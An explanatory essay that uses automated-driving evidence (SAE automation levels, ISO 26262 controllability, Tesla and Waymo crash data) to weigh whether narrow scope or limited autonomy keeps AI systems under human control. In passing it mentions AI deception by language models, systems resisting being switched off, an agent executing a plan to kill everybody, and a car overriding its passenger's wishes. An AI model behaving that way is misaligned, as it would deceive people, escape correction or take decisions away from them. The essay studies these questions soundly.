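# Task scope, autonomy and the control of AI: evidence from automated driving

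## What is the question, and why test it on cars?

Automated driving is the use of sensors, software and motors to do part or all of the work of driving a car. Systems range from a chime that warns of an obstacle to taxis that carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and people use them every day on public roads. This experience provides evidence for a wider dispute about what makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system hard for people to control. Some people think the danger comes from the breadth of a system's tasks, and expect a system with a single job to stay manageable. Others think it comes from how independently the system acts. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), for instance, links greater risk to less input from the user. If they are right, a system that acts without waiting for a person can escape control even if its job is narrow.

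Two cars are each following a truck that suddenly brakes. In one, a buzzer sounds, and avoiding the truck is up to the driver. The other brakes and steers around the truck by itself. Both systems have the same narrow job and may even use the same radar, but their mistakes have different consequences. If the first system reacts to a shadow, it startles the driver, whereas the second swerves into the next lane before anyone has judged whether the shadow mattered. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in office software, where an AI system's failures become actions, and not just bad advice, once it is allowed to act.

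SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, leaves warning systems off its scale of automation levels because they do not change the driver's role. It also leaves off automatic emergency braking because the braking is momentary. But emergency braking acts without waiting for a person, if only for about a second, so a system can be autonomous in that sense without having a high SAE level.

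### What "narrow" and "autonomous" can mean

People call a system narrow for several reasons, and one can apply without the others. One reason is its *task scope*, the range of different jobs that its makers built it to do or its owners allow it to do. A chess program and a driverless taxi both have a small task scope. Another is its *operating domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. Engineers call this the operational design domain, and SAE International gives some very restricted examples. One vehicle drives only inside a military base, by day, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another, a truck, carries parts from a sea port along a prescribed route to a distribution center 30 miles away.

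A system can also be narrow because it lacks the capability to do more. This is easy to confuse with a small operating domain, because a skilled system and an unskilled one can be restricted to the same area. SAE International illustrates the difference with a car that could drive on any road in the United States but, for legal or business reasons, may not cross into Canada or Mexico. That restriction has no bearing on how well the car drives. The distinction matters for control because a company can lift a restriction by changing its policy, perhaps overnight, while a missing capability has to be developed first.

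*Autonomy* is how far a system decides and acts without a person approving or correcting each step. It too is separate from capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a choice that developers make. They use "AI agent" to mean software that takes actions in some environment, such as clicking buttons or running code. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which runs in the background all day and does large volumes of sums unsupervised. This agent has high autonomy although it can do very little, while a far more capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy.

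Feng and colleagues then take a single agent, with the same model, tools and request for a study of the economic effects of generative AI, and vary only the user's role. As an "operator", the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. As a "consultant", the user can pause the agent and comment while it plans and carries out the research, but may have no way to take over. As an "observer", the user can do little except trigger an emergency stop. The design is neat, but it is only an illustration, and nobody measured how much control the user lost from one role to the next. Such measurements are rare. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability, which is a different property.

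Authority is separate from capability. An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need the manager's approval. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil engineering company, apply the same rule to software by rating what an agent can do and then deciding separately what it may do. They describe a data-engineering agent at their own firm that they rated as highly capable but deliberately held to a lower level of permission. It is more worrying when a system has more authority than its capability warrants, as when a driver dozes off while using a lane-keeping system.

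A system runs in a *closed loop* when it senses, acts, senses the result and acts again without needing a person in between. The car that steers around the truck runs in a closed loop, but the car with the buzzer needs its driver to complete the loop.

Task scope and autonomy give four combinations, each with a familiar example.

| | Low autonomy: a person acts on the output | High autonomy: the system acts without waiting |
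|---|---|---|
| **Narrow task scope** | A collision warning in a car | A driverless taxi |
| **Broad task scope** | A chatbot that only answers questions | An AI agent that browses, writes code and operates a computer by itself |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score real systems in a similar way, with separate scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy and for generality, their word for breadth. Waymo's driverless taxis get 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without tools, gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with access to tools, gets 3 and 3. These scores are the two researchers' judgments and the gaps are small, so real systems are less sharply divided than the table suggests. Still, the table shows where the two camps disagree. Both would expect little trouble from a collision warning and more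 from a general agent working alone, but they differ on whether the driverless taxi or the chatbot is harder to control.

### Control is not the same as safety

*Control*, for the purposes of this dispute, is the ability of responsible people to notice that a system is going wrong and to stop or correct it before serious harm. The definition has a clock in it. Control requires that

time to notice + time to decide + time to correct < time left before the harm.

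At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 31 meters a second. A driver who needs three seconds for the whole sequence travels more than 90 meters in that time. If the truck is 60 meters ahead, the driver has no control in the relevant sense, even though the brake works and the driver is legally allowed to use it.

The three parts follow the loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, take from control theory and neighboring fields. Sensing can fail because information arrives late or lacks detail, decision-making because the decision-maker freezes, and intervention because the action comes at the wrong moment. Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree, and as relative to a particular person or group. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi may have almost no say over the steering while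 the company that runs the fleet can still take every car off the road. Cars are fair evidence if, as Chin and colleagues argue, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence.

They define control more broadly, however, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, a passenger who reliably reaches the airport was in control throughout, even if she could not have corrected the car. This view has some merit, since most passengers want to arrive and do not want to supervise. But it makes control depend on the machine working well, and the argument over scope and autonomy is about what people can do when it does not. The narrower definition suits that argument better, provided it keeps its qualifications. SAE International avoids the colloquial use of "control" altogether, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" can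 wrongly suggest that humans have no authority left.

Safety is different from ease of correction, and a system can have one without the other. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems, defines functional safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk" from malfunctions in those systems, as quoted in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars, operating with no human driver inside to correct them, had a rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. An adaptive cruise control that gets too close to the car ahead in every bend is unsafe, but an attentive driver can correct it by touching the brake.

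Car engineers have long assessed the two separately. Under ISO 26262, they rate every hazard for severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how much of the time the car is in a situation where the hazard could arise) and controllability. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated mobility, defines controllability as the ability to avoid the harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may be the driver, the passengers or people near the car. Together, the three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how rigorous the engineering must be. Loss of braking on all four wheels is rated D, the strictest level.

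The scheme is hard to apply when there is no driver. According to *Controllability and Driving Automation*, analysts must then either assume the worst case, that nobody can control the hazard, or classify the risk by some other method and depart from the standard. If they assume the worst case, a fault that an alert driver could have managed gets a stricter rating, even though the fault, the speed and the road are the same. The stricter rating requires better engineering and does not predict more crashes. But it means that, under an existing safety standard, removing the driver removes a protection that something else must replace.

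### How the comparison works

The job of driving stays nearly the same from one system to the next, since somebody or something must always keep to the lane, keep a distance and avoid hitting people. Autonomy varies much more, from a warning buzzer to a car with no driver. SAE International calls a particular level of automation within a particular operating domain a "usage specification", and the possible pairings form a grid in which either can vary while the other is held fixed. If autonomy rises within the same operating domain, any decline in people's ability to notice and correct errors can be attributed to autonomy. If the operating domain widens at the same level of autonomy, any decline can be attributed to breadth, or at least to the kind of breadth that a car can have.

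That last qualification limits what evidence from cars can prove. A well-documented loss of control in a machine that only drives would refute the strong claim that a narrow task is *enough* to keep a system under control. The weaker claim, that narrowness *helps*, is harder to test. Operating domain is an imperfect stand-in for task scope, because a car that drives in more places is still only driving. No carmaker has yet sold a car that also does unrelated work, such as accounting, so the road record cannot show how adding other kinds of work would affect control.

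A more practical difficulty is that carmakers have built only some combinations of autonomy and task scope. SAE International's examples of usage specifications are a Level 2 feature on freeways, where the driver must supervise, and a Level 4 vehicle at low speed in city centers, which needs no driver. Real deployments have been similar. Drivers used Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, mostly on freeways, while Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways throughout the period Teoh and colleagues studied, July 2021 to December 2024. Comparing the two systems therefore also means comparing freeways with city streets.

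### What changes along with the automation

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows how much this can distort a result. It compares crash rates, which measure safety rather than control, but the same confounding factors affect any comparison of how well drivers step in. Tesla had reported far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot engaged than with only its active safety features, such as emergency braking. But in a study of real driving, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, which Goodall counted as freeways, compared with 30% of the other miles. Crashes are about 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

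The correction takes two steps. In the first quarter of 2021 Tesla's figures came to 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If *x* is the crash rate on freeways, then

0.93*x* + 0.07(2.01*x*) = 23.9,

which gives *x* ≈ 22.3. Now suppose that the same cars had covered the national mix of roads, 28% freeway and 72% other:

0.28*x* + 0.72(2.01*x*) ≈ 38.6.

The same correction barely changed the rate for cars with only the safety features, from 48.8 to 49.5. Averaged over eleven quarters, it reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters it turned the advantage into a disadvantage. The correction assumes that the ratio of 2.01, which comes from ordinary drivers, also holds for Autopilot. The split between road types comes from only 28 cars, many of them driven around Boston. The exact figure of 10% is therefore unreliable, but the correction is large enough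 to take seriously.

Tesla owners also tend to be older than other drivers. People aged 55 to 74 made up 47.5% of Tesla owners in one survey, compared with 27% of licensed American drivers, and hardly any owners were under 25. Adjusting for age raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. In addition, drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, so some of the riskier maneuvers count as manual driving.

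Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, checked for such differences by comparing crashes on different types of road. Nissan Rogues with partial automation, which supports steering, speed and following distance, crashed less on freeways and similar roads than Rogues with only crash-avoidance features. But they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 miles an hour or below, where drivers would seldom have had the automation on. This suggests that the advantage may well be due to the buyers or something else about the cars. BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency brake, which used a camera as well as radar. Cicchino dropped the comparison of rear-end crashes for these cars because the data could not separate the effects of the two systems.

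The way a manufacturer calculates its crash rates can also change the baseline. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the company's figures before and after it revised them in January 2023. For driving without Autopilot in the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The revised report combined the two categories and gave a rate of 101.6, which would imply that almost all of those miles were driven without the features. Yet emergency braking in a Tesla turns on by default at the start of every drive, and Goodall could not explain the discrepancy from the published data. Autopilot looks about twice as good when compared with the 101.6 rate as it does when compared with 48.8.

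Figures for driverless cars are even scarcer. American regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from those reports alone. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because the other companies publish little or no mileage data. With only one company to study, they could not separate the effect of having no driver from effects specific to Waymo.

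## Who blames breadth, and who blames autonomy?

Most of the people who argue over breadth and autonomy want to know how humans could keep control of a *superintelligence*, an AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. They mention cars only as a familiar example. But their arguments rest on general claims about machines that should also hold for driving, where there is evidence to test them.

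### Restricting the task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes a detailed case for narrow systems. An engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, he describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Together the services could do anything people asked of them, including building new services, but no single system would need to do everything. His reasons for thinking the individual services safe come to roughly this:

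1. When developers optimize a system for a bounded task and count the cost of computing, the system ends up without abilities that the task does not need.
2. A system cannot cause harm that requires abilities or information it lacks.
3. Developers can test a stable system with a single job extensively before they release it.
4. So a system with a single job has few ways to do unexpected harm, and its developers can find most of them in advance.

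Drexler compares the loss of unneeded abilities to vehicle design, where a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't set a speed record. Similarly, an efficient translation program won't plan a route for a car, because route planning would use computing time without improving the translations. A short task also helps. A system that developers have optimized only for the text in front of it gains nothing from what happens next year, so it has no reason to acquire money or computers, or to resist being switched off. Drexler accepts that a good translation system might draw on history, chemistry and much else, as long as its task stays bounded.

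Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a related point about predictability. A chess program may find moves that no human could foresee, but it will go on playing chess. People can't predict even what kinds of things a general system will do. His example is OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Its developers trained it to predict text, which looks like one bounded task, but predicting text well takes so many different skills that the model acquired abilities they had not intended. This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because training a system for one task keeps it narrow only if the task doesn't require a broad range of skills.

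Driving calls for a little breadth. Drexler gives the example of children chasing balls, which is rare on roads but common on playgrounds. A system that had learned about people only from road data might handle such a child badly. He would therefore build a car's software from several components, so that the car could draw on knowledge of human behavior from outside traffic.

Drexler regards self-driving cars as agents, but he does not object to them because they learn as a fleet. The cars send their experience to a central developer, who can test new software before sending it out to all of them. Suppose that *N* cars run the same software and engineers fix every new error promptly after it first appears. Then the chance that any given car will be the one to meet a given error is at most 1/*N*, or 0.01% in a fleet of 10,000 cars. This result depends heavily on how quickly the engineers fix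 errors. If they take a month to find the cause, all 10,000 cars carry the same fault for that month. Even a quick fix does not protect the first car that meets the error.

The argument that narrow systems are safer because they lack certain abilities is weaker for a car than for a translation program. A car that can only drive won't design a virus or empty a bank account, but it can still hit a pedestrian. The case for narrowness in cars therefore rests mostly on testing. Drexler himself warns that flexible action in the physical world carries special risks, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

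He also expects machines to make some decisions without waiting for people. Computers react faster than humans when controlling vehicles, so there is strong pressure to let them make such "tactical" decisions. He thinks people will keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. At a car company, this would mean the software brakes, while people decide which software to release and where it may drive.

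If Drexler is right, people should lose little control when a car becomes more autonomous, provided it still only drives and its developers test it well. Shrinking its operating domain should improve control a good deal, because there would be fewer situations to test and fewer surprises.

### Restricting the freedom to act

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) proposed a different restriction, which was to build a powerful AI as a *tool* rather than as an agent with a goal of its own to pursue. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. He thought the institute had simply assumed that a powerful AI would be an agent.

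Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximize some quantity *P*, given a set of data *D*. A tool then reports the answer to its user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out *A*. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. *Tools versus agents*, a later post about his proposal, gives the hypothetical example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everybody or to cure all diseases. A tool would show its user both plans, whereas an agent would carry out the one with the higher score.

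Of the two cars behind the braking truck, the one with the buzzer has a tool and the one that brakes for itself has an agent. Spelled out for machines in general, the argument against autonomy is:

1. A system's mistake does no harm until somebody or something acts on it.
2. A person who has to approve or carry out the action can catch the mistake first.
3. The more steps a system takes without a person, the more of its mistakes become actions before anyone has checked them.
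4. So people lose control as autonomy rises, even if the task stays narrow.

Karnofsky expected even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have an extremely broad range of abilities, to be "far more safe" as a tool, so his argument does not blame breadth. He also thought developers could let a system skip human review of a step, such as data collection, once that review had shown that the system did it properly. This brings him closer to Drexler than their labels suggest, because both would give a machine more freedom based on experience within a particular domain.

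His proposal assumes that the user has time to think. A driver choosing a route at home can compare the alternatives, but when a truck brakes ahead, a tool may leave the decision to a driver who has no time to make it.

Karnofsky offered only two categories. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, describes five levels of software that uses an AI model. At the first level, the program only displays what the model produces. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it chooses a tool and tells it what to do, for example by searching a calendar for particular dates. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it. People give up some control at each step up the scale.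 With a multi-step agent, for example, they still determine which functions exist, but the system decides which to use, when and how.

Mitchell and her colleagues considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow as users cede control. For efficiency and several other values, they expected both benefits and risks. Their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgment based on earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They did not measure how much harm systems at each level had caused. They list the number of tasks an agent can perform separately from its autonomy, and they also warn that an agent connected to more systems, such as a bank account, can do more damage.

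One of their historical examples involves a narrow system. In 1980, computers whose only job was to warn of an attack wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people compared the different warning systems and found that the alarm was false. The mistake did not start a war because people stood between the warning and the response, and they had minutes to check it, far longer than a driver gets.

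Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, distinguish systems that achieve the objectives people give them, systems that can also adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. They oppose AI that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight, but don't object to less autonomy than that, except in weapons. They argue that even weapons that only adapt could threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversees them. Much of their evidence concerns deception and similar behavior by general-purpose language models. Those models are broad, so this evidence shows little about what autonomy would do in a narrow system.

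Neither ban would cover a driverless taxi, because it does not write its own code as it drives and its passenger chooses the destination. On Mitchell's scale it is something like a multi-step agent, and on Adewumi's it adapts to its surroundings but has no objectives of its own. The reasoning behind the bans still applies to it. Each step from a warning buzzer to a driverless car probably leaves people less able to catch the car's errors in time. A smaller operating domain may reduce the car's errors, but the remaining ones will probably be about as hard for people to correct.

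### Danger in the combination

Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. He thinks the main danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, not from breadth or autonomy alone. He defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. So far only humans have had all three properties at a high level. He argues that a machine that also had them could replace people wholesale and would not remain their tool. He wants governments to prohibit the most powerful machines of this kind and to encourage systems that lack at least one of the three properties.

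In its chapter "Engineering the future", *Keep the Future Human* lists the least problematic AI systems. They include an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. The list also includes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and which Aguirre describes as capable but narrow and "very controllable". Anyone who blames autonomy has to explain why the bidding bot is on this list, since it spends its owner's money without asking.

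The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Aguirre seems to rank systems by the damage they could do to society. Perhaps nobody could stop a bidding bot in the half second before it overpays, but its owner would lose only some money. If control means being able to correct a system in time, the bot is hard to control and nearly harmless. An autonomous weapon, which Adewumi and colleagues regard as a threat to human existence, also has a narrow task and acts without waiting for a human, but a single mistake can do far more harm. This suggests that scope and autonomy are not enough to explain how dangerous a system is, whichever of the two weakens control more.

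A driverless car is more like the weapon than the bot is, because its mistakes can kill. Aguirre gives autonomous vehicles as an example of AI that is strong in autonomy but not in generality. If such a car also drives as well as a human expert, it is strong in two of his three properties. Under his proposed rules, its developer would then have to register it with a national authority before training it. Before releasing it, the developer would need independent audits and an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set limit.

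He would make companies that build AI with all three properties liable for any harm it causes, even if they had taken every care. A system with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks could qualify for an exemption that makes its developer liable only if at fault. A driverless taxi seems like a good candidate for the exemption.

Aguirre thinks that even a narrow autonomous tool needs further work to make it safe. *Keep the Future Human* calls for guarantees that limit what such a tool can do, each with a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures of this kind. His approach implies that audits and regulation can manage the risks of more autonomy in a car. A smaller operating domain should make those risks easier to manage, because a developer needs less evidence to support a failure rate for ten streets than for a whole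 country.

### Will tools stay tools?

Even if tools are safer, people may not want them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will win customers from tools and also become more intelligent. He points out that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about the route.

The commercial argument starts from the time that human checks take. If a check takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, the process can become at most 1/*h* times faster, however much everything else speeds up. A trading firm whose staff take up half the time can therefore at most double its speed, while a rival that drops the check can go much faster. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, which lost heavily when its high-speed trading went wrong. He argues that no firm in that business could keep many people in the loop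 and stay profitable, which makes it hard for people to find a problem and intervene before the losses mount. Trading software is similar to Aguirre's bidding bot, but here the damage was serious, at least for the firm.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always report its answer and do nothing else. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. An agent can also learn by acting. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a record of its movements contains hardly any successes to learn from. If the arm instead adjusts each attempt based on the result of the last, it can gradually learn to grip.

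None of this shows that agents are as easy to correct as tools, but some of Gwern's other points are relevant to control. People who trust a tool check its answers less, and a summary may leave out the drawback that would have mattered to them. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the human at first added a great deal. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, were increasingly deciding games. A tool with many users can also change the world without acting itself. When thousands of drivers follow the same navigation app, they change the traffic that the app is supposed to predict, and can make it worse for everyone.

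Karnofsky had already considered the objection that people would build agents in a race for power. He answered that anyone who released a powerful agent without being sure it was safe would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed, and he proposed security measures to stop such people. He may be right, but he concedes that the temptation exists. Drexler questions whether it does, arguing that a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people lose little by making the final choice themselves. His argument is most persuasive for slow decisions, such as a company's strategy, and much less so for braking, where he agrees that the need for speed favors letting the machine decide.

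Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may delay the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Events have largely matched his expectation. By 2025, Aguirre was describing a shift among AI companies toward general agents that could work autonomously at an expert level. Aguirre would rely on law, with limits on computing power and strict liability for the most dangerous combination of properties, rather than hope that customers will prefer tools.

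Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that either restriction can last once systems become very capable. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His example is a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that exercise would be good for them.

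The better a car protects its passenger from their own bad orders, the less say the passenger has over where it goes. Yampolskiy sees no arrangement that provides both complete safety and complete control. His conclusion is about machines that understand people's interests better than people do, so evidence from today's cars can neither confirm nor refute it. A modest version of the same trade-off does apply to today's cars, since a car that obeys every order will also carry out foolish ones.

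### What each view predicts for cars

None of these writers made forecasts for car fleets, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. Crash counts alone cannot settle the dispute, because nearly everyone would expect a car to crash less on a few familiar streets than on every road in the country. The disagreement is about the errors it still makes. A loss of control in a car that only drives would refute the claim that a narrow task is enough to keep an AI under control. It would count against the view that autonomy is to blame if a company removed the driver and its staff could still catch errors as reliably as the driver did.

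Speed complicates the comparison because an operating domain can include a speed limit. Even someone who puts all the blame on autonomy should expect a low limit to improve control, since it gives people more time to step in. Restricting a car to certain streets or to good weather, without changing its speed, is a cleaner test of whether breadth matters.

| View | Autonomy rises, but the car still only drives | The operating domain shrinks, but autonomy stays the same |
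|---|---|---|
| **Restrict scope** (Drexler) | Little loss of control, if developers test the software well and fix errors across the fleet | A clear gain, with fewer situations to test and fewer surprises |
| **Restrict autonomy** (Karnofsky; Mitchell and her colleagues; Adewumi and colleagues) | A loss at every step, as more errors become actions before anyone checks them | Fewer errors, but each one is as hard to correct as before unless the car also drives more slowly |
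| **Avoid the combination** (Aguirre) | Some loss, which audits and regulation can manage because the car is not general | Some gain, because developers can support a safety guarantee more easily |
| **Tools give way to agents** (Gwern) | Customers and companies favor the change, and people who still supervise become worse at it | No clear prediction |
| **Neither restriction lasts** (Yampolskiy) | No clear prediction for today's cars, because the argument is about far more capable systems | No clear prediction, for the same reason |

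## What do the driving automation levels measure?

Testing these predictions requires a way to tell whether one car is more autonomous than another. The usual measure is the 0-to-5 scale in SAE International's standard J3016. A level describes which parts of the driving a system does and which it leaves to a person. This is close to autonomy but not the same. For example, the step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only where the car can drive.

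### The parts of driving

SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort includes deciding when to overtake and how fast to drive. Operational effort consists of split-second corrections to the steering, brakes and accelerator. A woman who sets out to visit her sister, overtakes a bus and steadies the wheel against a gust of wind has made all three. The scale leaves out strategic effort, so a car can reach the highest level and still go only where its passenger sends it. Drexler drew nearly the same line between tactical and strategic decisions.

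The tactical and operational parts of driving make up the *dynamic driving task*. It includes steering, managing speed, planning maneuvers and signaling to other people on the road. It also includes *object and event detection and response*, which means noticing, recognizing and reacting to what happens around the car. A driver does all of this in about a second when she sees a ball roll into the street, expects a child to follow and brakes.

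Sometimes a system can't continue driving because a part has failed or the car is leaving its operating domain. The response, whether by a person or the system, is called the *fallback*. A person may take over and keep driving, but an automated system has to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the fault and the road, the car may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane. Stopping in a busy lane is risky, but it may be the least dangerous option left.

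A system that can drive may still be unable to perform the fallback. SAE International gives the example of a system that handles freeway traffic jams by itself but needs a person to steer around a crash scene.

### Who does what at each level

The level depends on how the system and the person divide these duties. The names in the table come from the 2021 edition. SAE International issued a new edition with plainer descriptions in September 2026. For example, it describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed with continual supervision.

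| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No driving automation** | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| **1: Driver assistance** | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| **2: Partial driving automation** | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| **3: Conditional driving automation** | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
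| **4: High driving automation** | System | System | System | Limited |
| **5: Full driving automation** | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Systems at Levels 1 and 2 react to some of what is around them, such as the car ahead, but they can't recognize some events, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, says that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, even if the car is controlling its own steering and speed.

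At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must still respond when the system alerts them to take over. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which people can do without listening for it. The person must also react to obvious faults that trigger no alert. For example, they should take over if a front tire bursts and the car pulls to the left, but they are not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

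Three of SAE International's examples show how much time the person gets to respond to a failure. In a Level 1 car, a camera fails, and the system stops steering just as it displays a warning, so the driver must steer at once. In a Level 3 car, a radar sensor fails, and the system slows down but keeps driving for several seconds while the person prepares to take over. (Experiments on takeovers can test whether that is enough time.) In a Level 4 car, a computing module fails, and a backup module brings the car to a stop without anyone's help.

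The levels also differ in how easily a person can overrule the system. Up to Level 3, the system hands over control as soon as the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, and some cars have no steering wheel or pedals. For example, if someone asks to drive while the car is in a high-speed convoy, with gaps too small for a human driver to manage, the system may first leave the convoy. Yampolskiy would call this implicit control. The delay may well prevent a crash, but someone who has noticed a real error could have to wait while the system continues making it.

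### The operating domain is a separate entry

A system's level and its operating domain can vary independently, so a usage specification gives both. Three adaptive cruise control systems could all be Level 1 even if one worked only at high speeds, another only at low speeds and the third at any speed. For simplicity, however, SAE International combines level and operating domain in a single scale.

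The simplification is misleading at Level 5, because Level 4 and Level 5 systems have exactly the same duties. A system is Level 5 if it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could, at least within its region of the world. It may still pull over and wait during a flood or a white-out snowstorm. SAE International based its scale on an earlier one from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, which had no equivalent of Level 5. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) describes Level 5 as very hard to achieve. Since a Level 4 car already drives without a human driver, the remaining difficulty is driving in a wider range of places and conditions.

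A shuttle that drives a fixed loop around a university campus, by day and at 10 miles an hour, is Level 4 if it steers, watches for pedestrians and parks itself when something breaks. A family car is Level 2 if its software steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road, even if its operating domain is much larger and covers almost any road in the country.

If a mattress falls off a truck in front of the shuttle, the shuttle has to detect it and stop. The family car may brake for the mattress too, but its driver has to be ready in case it doesn't. If fog comes down and the shuttle's domain excludes fog, the shuttle must recognize this and stop. In the family car, the driver decides whether to keep using the software. More generally, engineers design Level 3 and 4 systems to enforce the limits of their own domains, whereas at Levels 1 and 2 the driver judges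 when to switch the system on.

Changing one thing at a time shows what the level depends on:

- If the company lets the shuttle drive all over the city at 40 miles an hour, its job becomes much harder, but it is still Level 4.
- If the carmaker restricts its software to the campus loop, the family car is still Level 2.
- If the shuttle carries an attendant during a trial, it is still Level 4, because the level depends on the design of the finished product.
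- If the shuttle learns to drive on practically every road in the country, in any weather that people drive in, it becomes Level 5, although its passengers have no less to do than before.

The two vehicles are useful for the dispute because the shuttle is more autonomous than the car but operates in a much smaller domain. Their levels do not show which of them people can stop in time. SAE International mentions that passengers in a vehicle without a driver's seat may have an emergency stop lever. If a passenger took three seconds to notice a hazard and pull the lever, the shuttle would travel only about 13 meters in that time, compared with more than 90 meters for the family car at 70 miles an hour. The shuttle's passenger might well prevent a collision that the car's driver could not, but only because the shuttle is slow, and only if someone on board is looking out of the window.

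### What a level leaves out

A system can have a high automation level and an easy task. Airport shuttles and people movers have run at Level 4 for decades on tracks closed off by barriers. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has to be far more capable, despite its lower level.

The level isn't a safety rating either. A company could give a Level 4 car poor brakes and bad software without changing its level. In the 2026 edition of J3016, SAE International states that the document is not a safety standard. Safety rules must come from other documents, such as the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which was formally approved in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026).

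The manufacturer assigns a system's level based on how it intends people to use the system. According to SAE International, no test or set of tests can conclusively establish the level. If someone falls asleep in a Level 3 car, they have improperly abandoned their role, but the car is still Level 3 and they still count as ready to take over under the classification. This is a serious limitation for research on control, because control depends on whether the person is actually awake.

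A single car can also have several levels. It might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 steering and speed control on highways, a Level 3 traffic jam system and Level 4 parking, using much of the same hardware. The car's level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on. If a crash report gives only the car's model, readers can't tell how autonomous the car was when it crashed.

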